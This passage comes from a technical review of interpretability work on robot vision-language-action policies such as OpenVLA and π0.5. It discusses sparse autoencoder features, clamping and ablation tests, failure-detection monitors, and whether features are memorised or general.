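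MIND's rule therefore selects features whose firing is informative. In the example, the gripper is almost certainly about to close when the feature fires. But the feature does not fire for 89% of closures, and the rule would accept one that misses 95%, so the absence of a firing is only weak evidence that the gripper will stay open. This matters because MIND later explains failures by the concepts that did not appear.

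### Which names held up

On OpenVLA, 15 to 31 features kept the name of a decision at unseen starting positions, depending on the set of tasks, and 13 to 28 kept the name of a state. No neuron in the feed-forward layers, single activation or random direction kept a name. Neither did any feature of an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of OpenVLA.

The contrast was smaller in policies with an action expert. The table counts the concepts for which at least one name held on new episodes. LingBot-VLA controls a two-armed robot. The rows for the physical robot count only concepts read from the backbone at the last word of the instruction.

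| Policy and task | Sparse features | Single activations | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 37–39 | 22–29 | 14 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 16–23 | 12–14 | 12 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 42–53 | 13–16 | 8–11 |
| π0.5, physical robot, stove | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5, physical robot, cups | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In LingBot-VLA, single activations were nearly as good as sparse features for identifying movements, but much worse for identifying the robot's state. Ahmed and colleagues explain that many directions in an action expert already vary with the action it is generating.

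OpenVLA's original activations may still contain these concepts despite the zeros. On the physical robot, no single activation in the backbone could be matched to a concept either, but a linear probe recovered the concepts with a median AUC above 0.99. The information was therefore present, spread over many activations.

The firing levels may also disadvantage ordinary units. An ordinary unit is active on almost every input, so it may exceed 30% of its maximum on a large share of frames. With a cutoff comparable to network dissection's, which keeps only the top 0.5% of activations, some neurons might have passed MIND's precision test, though many would then have failed on recall.

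### Fixing a feature's value

A feature's name shows only that the feature is active at the right times. To test whether a feature affects OpenVLA's actions, Ahmed and colleagues used a method they call clamping, in which they fixed the feature's activation at 1.5 times its recorded maximum while the robot ran. They measured the share of steps on which the arm moved in the direction in the feature's name.

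The experiments covered seven motions in up to three sets of tasks, for a total of 14 cases. In 12 of them, clamping one feature raised the share from 0–25% to 92–100%. Where the arm changed position, it ended 5 to 22 cm from its unclamped course after twenty steps. Clamping other features or adding random directions of equal length never raised the share by more than 8 percentage points in these cases. A direction trained on the concept's labels worked about as well as the single feature.

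The two weak cases were both downward movements, where the share rose from 34% to 68% and from 35% to 54%. Adding together all the features with that name raised the share to 100%, so the concept was apparently spread over several features. Where no name for a motion had been confirmed, Ahmed and colleagues clamped the feature that best matched the motion, so not all 12 successes test a confirmed name.

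This is much better evidence of use than a precision score, and the random controls rule out a general disturbance. But the clamp holds the feature above any value it normally reaches, for the whole attempt. The result therefore shows that the feature can drive the arm, but not how much the arm normally depends on it. Setting the feature to zero would test that.

### Features with the opposite effect

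On π0.5, clamping a feature moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction. With the feature named "+x" clamped, only 6% of steps went in the +x direction, compared with 48% when random features were clamped and 36% with no clamp.

The feature's name was accurate, because it reliably fired when the arm was about to move along +x. Ahmed and colleagues calculated the gradient of the action with respect to the activations in layer 11 of the action expert. They compared it with nine named features, four sums of features with related names, and four probes trained on labels. Each of the 17 directions predicted an action but pointed partly against that action's gradient, with cosines from −0.08 to −0.26. Two random directions in that layer's 1,024-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

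The features that did push the arm along +x were poor predictors of that movement. Of the 20 features most aligned with the gradient, 14 were labeled "−x", with precision too low for MIND to accept. Clamping one of them raised the share of +x steps from 36% to 100%, but the robot then failed every attempt at its task.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the reversal lies in how π0.5 encodes decisions. It may result from the way the action expert refines its output, though they did not test this. At each step, the network receives a partly finished action and computes a correction. If the finished movement should be 0.50 and the current draft is 0.48, the correction is +0.02. A direction that represents the draft will predict the final movement well, but raising the represented draft to 0.60 makes the correction −0.10, which pushes the movement the other way. Such directions do exist, since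 on the physical robot, 57–59% of the variance in the action expert at the last refinement step was a copy of the action being written.

The reversal could make TCAV scores misleading, though this is an inference and not a result of the paper. Suppose an analyst trains a CAV to separate time steps when π0.5 moves along +x from other time steps. The classifier would be accurate, but the CAV would point partly against the gradient of the +x movement. Most sensitivities could then be negative, and **the TCAV score could be close to zero for a concept the policy uses**. Anyone who took a low score to mean "not used" would dismiss a direction that can nearly stop the arm from moving along +x.

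A score near zero should therefore be followed by a test with a finite step in both directions. None of the 17 directions was a difference of means, so a CAV computed that way might behave differently. The choice of method matters because classifier weights can follow unrelated signals, as Pahde and colleagues showed.

### Detecting and explaining failures

MIND also uses the named features to raise an alarm when an attempt is going wrong. At each step, it records whether each feature is active, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it switched on or off. A classifier trained on successful and failed attempts turns this record into a score. The alarm sounds when the score stays above a threshold for three frames.

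The table gives the AUC for telling failed attempts from successful ones, compared with a similar monitor that receives the layer's full activations.

| Setting | Named features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| LingBot-VLA, pot | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| LingBot-VLA, bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
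| π0.5, simulation | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| π0.5, physical robot, stove | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π0.5, physical robot, cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

For π0.5 in simulation, the difference between 0.991 and 0.988 is well within the margin of error. With only named features, the monitor raised fewer false alarms (3% of successful attempts versus 6%) and caught failures sooner (a median of 10 steps after the attempt went wrong versus 25). Restricting the monitor to these features therefore caused no measurable loss in performance here.

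On the physical robot, the margins of error for both monitors included chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the recordings. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9–14% of its frames showed the failure, compared with 64–66% for OpenVLA. When they reduced the OpenVLA data to the same number of attempts as the robot data, the median AUC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. A shortage of attempts is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although a real robot also differs from a simulator in other ways.

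Other versions of the monitor reached 0.84 on the stove task and 0.70 on the cups. Ahmed and colleagues had defined these versions in advance, but they picked the best one for each task based on the results. With only 19 and 22 attempts, this makes the figures optimistic.

Because a linear score is a sum, MIND can explain an alarm by adding up how much each concept's features pushed the score above its usual value. A language model then turns the largest contributions into a short note. If the feature for "gripper closing next" was active while the one for "gripper near the bowl" was not, the note might describe an early decision to close the gripper. The monitor that scored 0.991 on π0.5 used decision trees, so its score does not split into a simple sum.

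The notes mostly agreed with the record of active features, but they rarely identified the type of failure. For OpenVLA, the notes gave the right type for 15 of 48 failures, and a mechanical rule using the same record got 16 right. For π0.5 in simulation, the notes were right 33% of the time and the rule 36%. On the stove task, the notes were right for 3 of the 8 failures that could be scored.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to a concept list that lacks the phases needed to tell the failures apart. The low minimum for recall may also contribute. According to the note on one OpenVLA failure, no feature for a grasp had activated. If those features respond to only a small share of real grasps, their inactivity is weak evidence that the policy did not represent one. MIND can combine several features for a concept, so the useful figure would be their joint recall on successful attempts.

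### Are most features memorised?

Swann and colleagues had earlier been more pessimistic about VLA features. They also trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5 and OpenVLA, but first averaged each frame's tokens into one vector. They called a feature general if it responded to the same kind of event in many episodes, and memorised if it was tied to a particular episode or scene.

Inspecting thousands of features by hand was impractical, so they labelled 30 per dataset and trained a classifier on four statistics. These were the share of episodes in which the feature fires, the number of times it switches on per episode, its peak activation, and how long it stays active. The classifier marked these shares as memorised:

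| Policy | Robot data used for fine-tuning | Memorised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO, simulated table-top tasks | 99.6% |
| π0.5 | LIBERO | 97.4% |
| π0.5 | DROID, real and much more varied scenes | 89.2% |

The classifier probably exaggerates memorisation. For LIBERO, it computes the probability that a feature is general from

−4.20 + 1.89 × onsets + 1.80 × coverage + 0.52 × peak − 0.36 × duration,

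where a total above zero means "general". A feature that switches on exactly once in every episode gets −4.20 + 1.89 + 1.80 = −0.51 from the first three terms. It therefore counts as memorised unless its average peak is about 1 or more. Swann and colleagues give an example of the problem: a feature that fires at the start of 73% of episodes, whatever the task, and seems to represent the robot's home position. Its average peak is 0.037, and the classifier calls it memorised.

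The comparison between datasets is more reliable than the percentages, as Swann and colleagues say. It suggests that more varied training data leads to more general features.

Some of the general features also had clear effects. One was active just before a grasp, when the gripper was above an object. When Swann and colleagues added its direction to the activations, the arm hovered over the object without picking it up. Adding a feature for carrying objects made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. Many other features with clear meanings had little or no predictable effect.

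Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high share of memorised features comes from averaging the tokens and from names that nobody tested on new episodes. Grant and colleagues provide some support on the first point. They replaced activations in π0.5 with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and the robot succeeded in 81% of attempts when the autoencoder handled each token separately, but only 3% when it used an average. (They averaged the action tokens, while Swann and colleagues mainly studied features of the backbone, so the result carries over only in part.)

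But MIND's figures do not show that general features are common. At most 59 of the 16,384 features (0.4%) in an OpenVLA autoencoder kept a decision or state name at unseen starting positions. Swann and colleagues classed 42 of 9,389 OpenVLA features (0.4%) as general. The two figures measure different things, since an unnamed feature may be general but encode a concept missing from the list. MIND shows that some VLA features have precise meanings that carry over to new episodes, but it does not establish what the rest represent.

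### Events instead of names

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) rank features without naming them. They find key moments in a gripper's path, such as turns and stops, and group similar moments into events. A feature ranks highly if its activation jumps, drops or peaks at an event. They then set the top features to zero, one at a time, and measure how often the robot completes its task.

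| Part of the policy | Success before | Change, event-ranked features | Change, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | −19.2 points | +0.7 |
| π0.5 backbone | about 97% | −0.7 to −2.7 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| π0.5 action expert | 96.4% | −81.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

Removing features tests whether a policy normally depends on them, which clamping does not test. In OpenVLA, removing the features with the highest average activation lowered success by only about 4 points, while removing those ranked by events lowered it far more. In the action expert, success collapsed under every ranking, so timing did not identify especially important features. In both models, removing a feature chosen for one task hurt other tasks about as much. The features probably help with moving objects in general, and Jin and colleagues say that their individual meanings remain unclear.

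Choosing features by rank was not always necessary. In each of two tasks with a bowl, Jin and colleagues found a feature that, when amplified by half, made the arm lift the bowl 6 to 7 cm higher without any failures. One of these features was highly ranked, but the other came from the random sample.

Jin and colleagues also found that an autoencoder can reproduce activations almost perfectly and still lose information the policy uses. In layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance, but the robot never succeeded when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. They therefore add only the change in the chosen feature to the original activations.

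Grant and colleagues removed single features too. Depending on the policy, this had no effect in 28–92% of concept-task combinations, possibly because other features take over, as with units in an image classifier. In most layers of the π0.5 action expert, however, at least 40% of the removals cut success by half or more, which agrees with the collapse that Jin and colleagues saw.

### Object or location?

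Grant and colleagues also raise a problem that affects every feature name involving an object. Each object tends to appear in the same place in the training data, so a feature that seems to represent "gripper near the bowl" may instead represent "gripper near the bowl's usual location".

To see which of these drives the arm, the researchers recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. The robot followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 attempts. In tests with a physical arm, they moved the object 10–15 cm from its position in the recording, and in all 50 attempts the gripper closed where the object had been.

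They interpret this as evidence that the policy stores movements as fixed coordinates. The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because they overwrote all the action tokens in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. That is close to copying the finished action, which will send the robot to the old location regardless of how the earlier layers represent the object. An earlier benchmark they cite is better evidence: small changes in object position reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero and π0.5's to at most 38%.

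MIND's tests on π0.5 in simulation partly address the concern. Ahmed and colleagues moved the objects by up to 13 cm and rotated them, and many feature names still applied. To check a particular feature directly, such as one named for the bowl, researchers can move the bowl well away from its usual place and send the gripper to both locations. If the feature represents the bowl, it should fire only at the new location.
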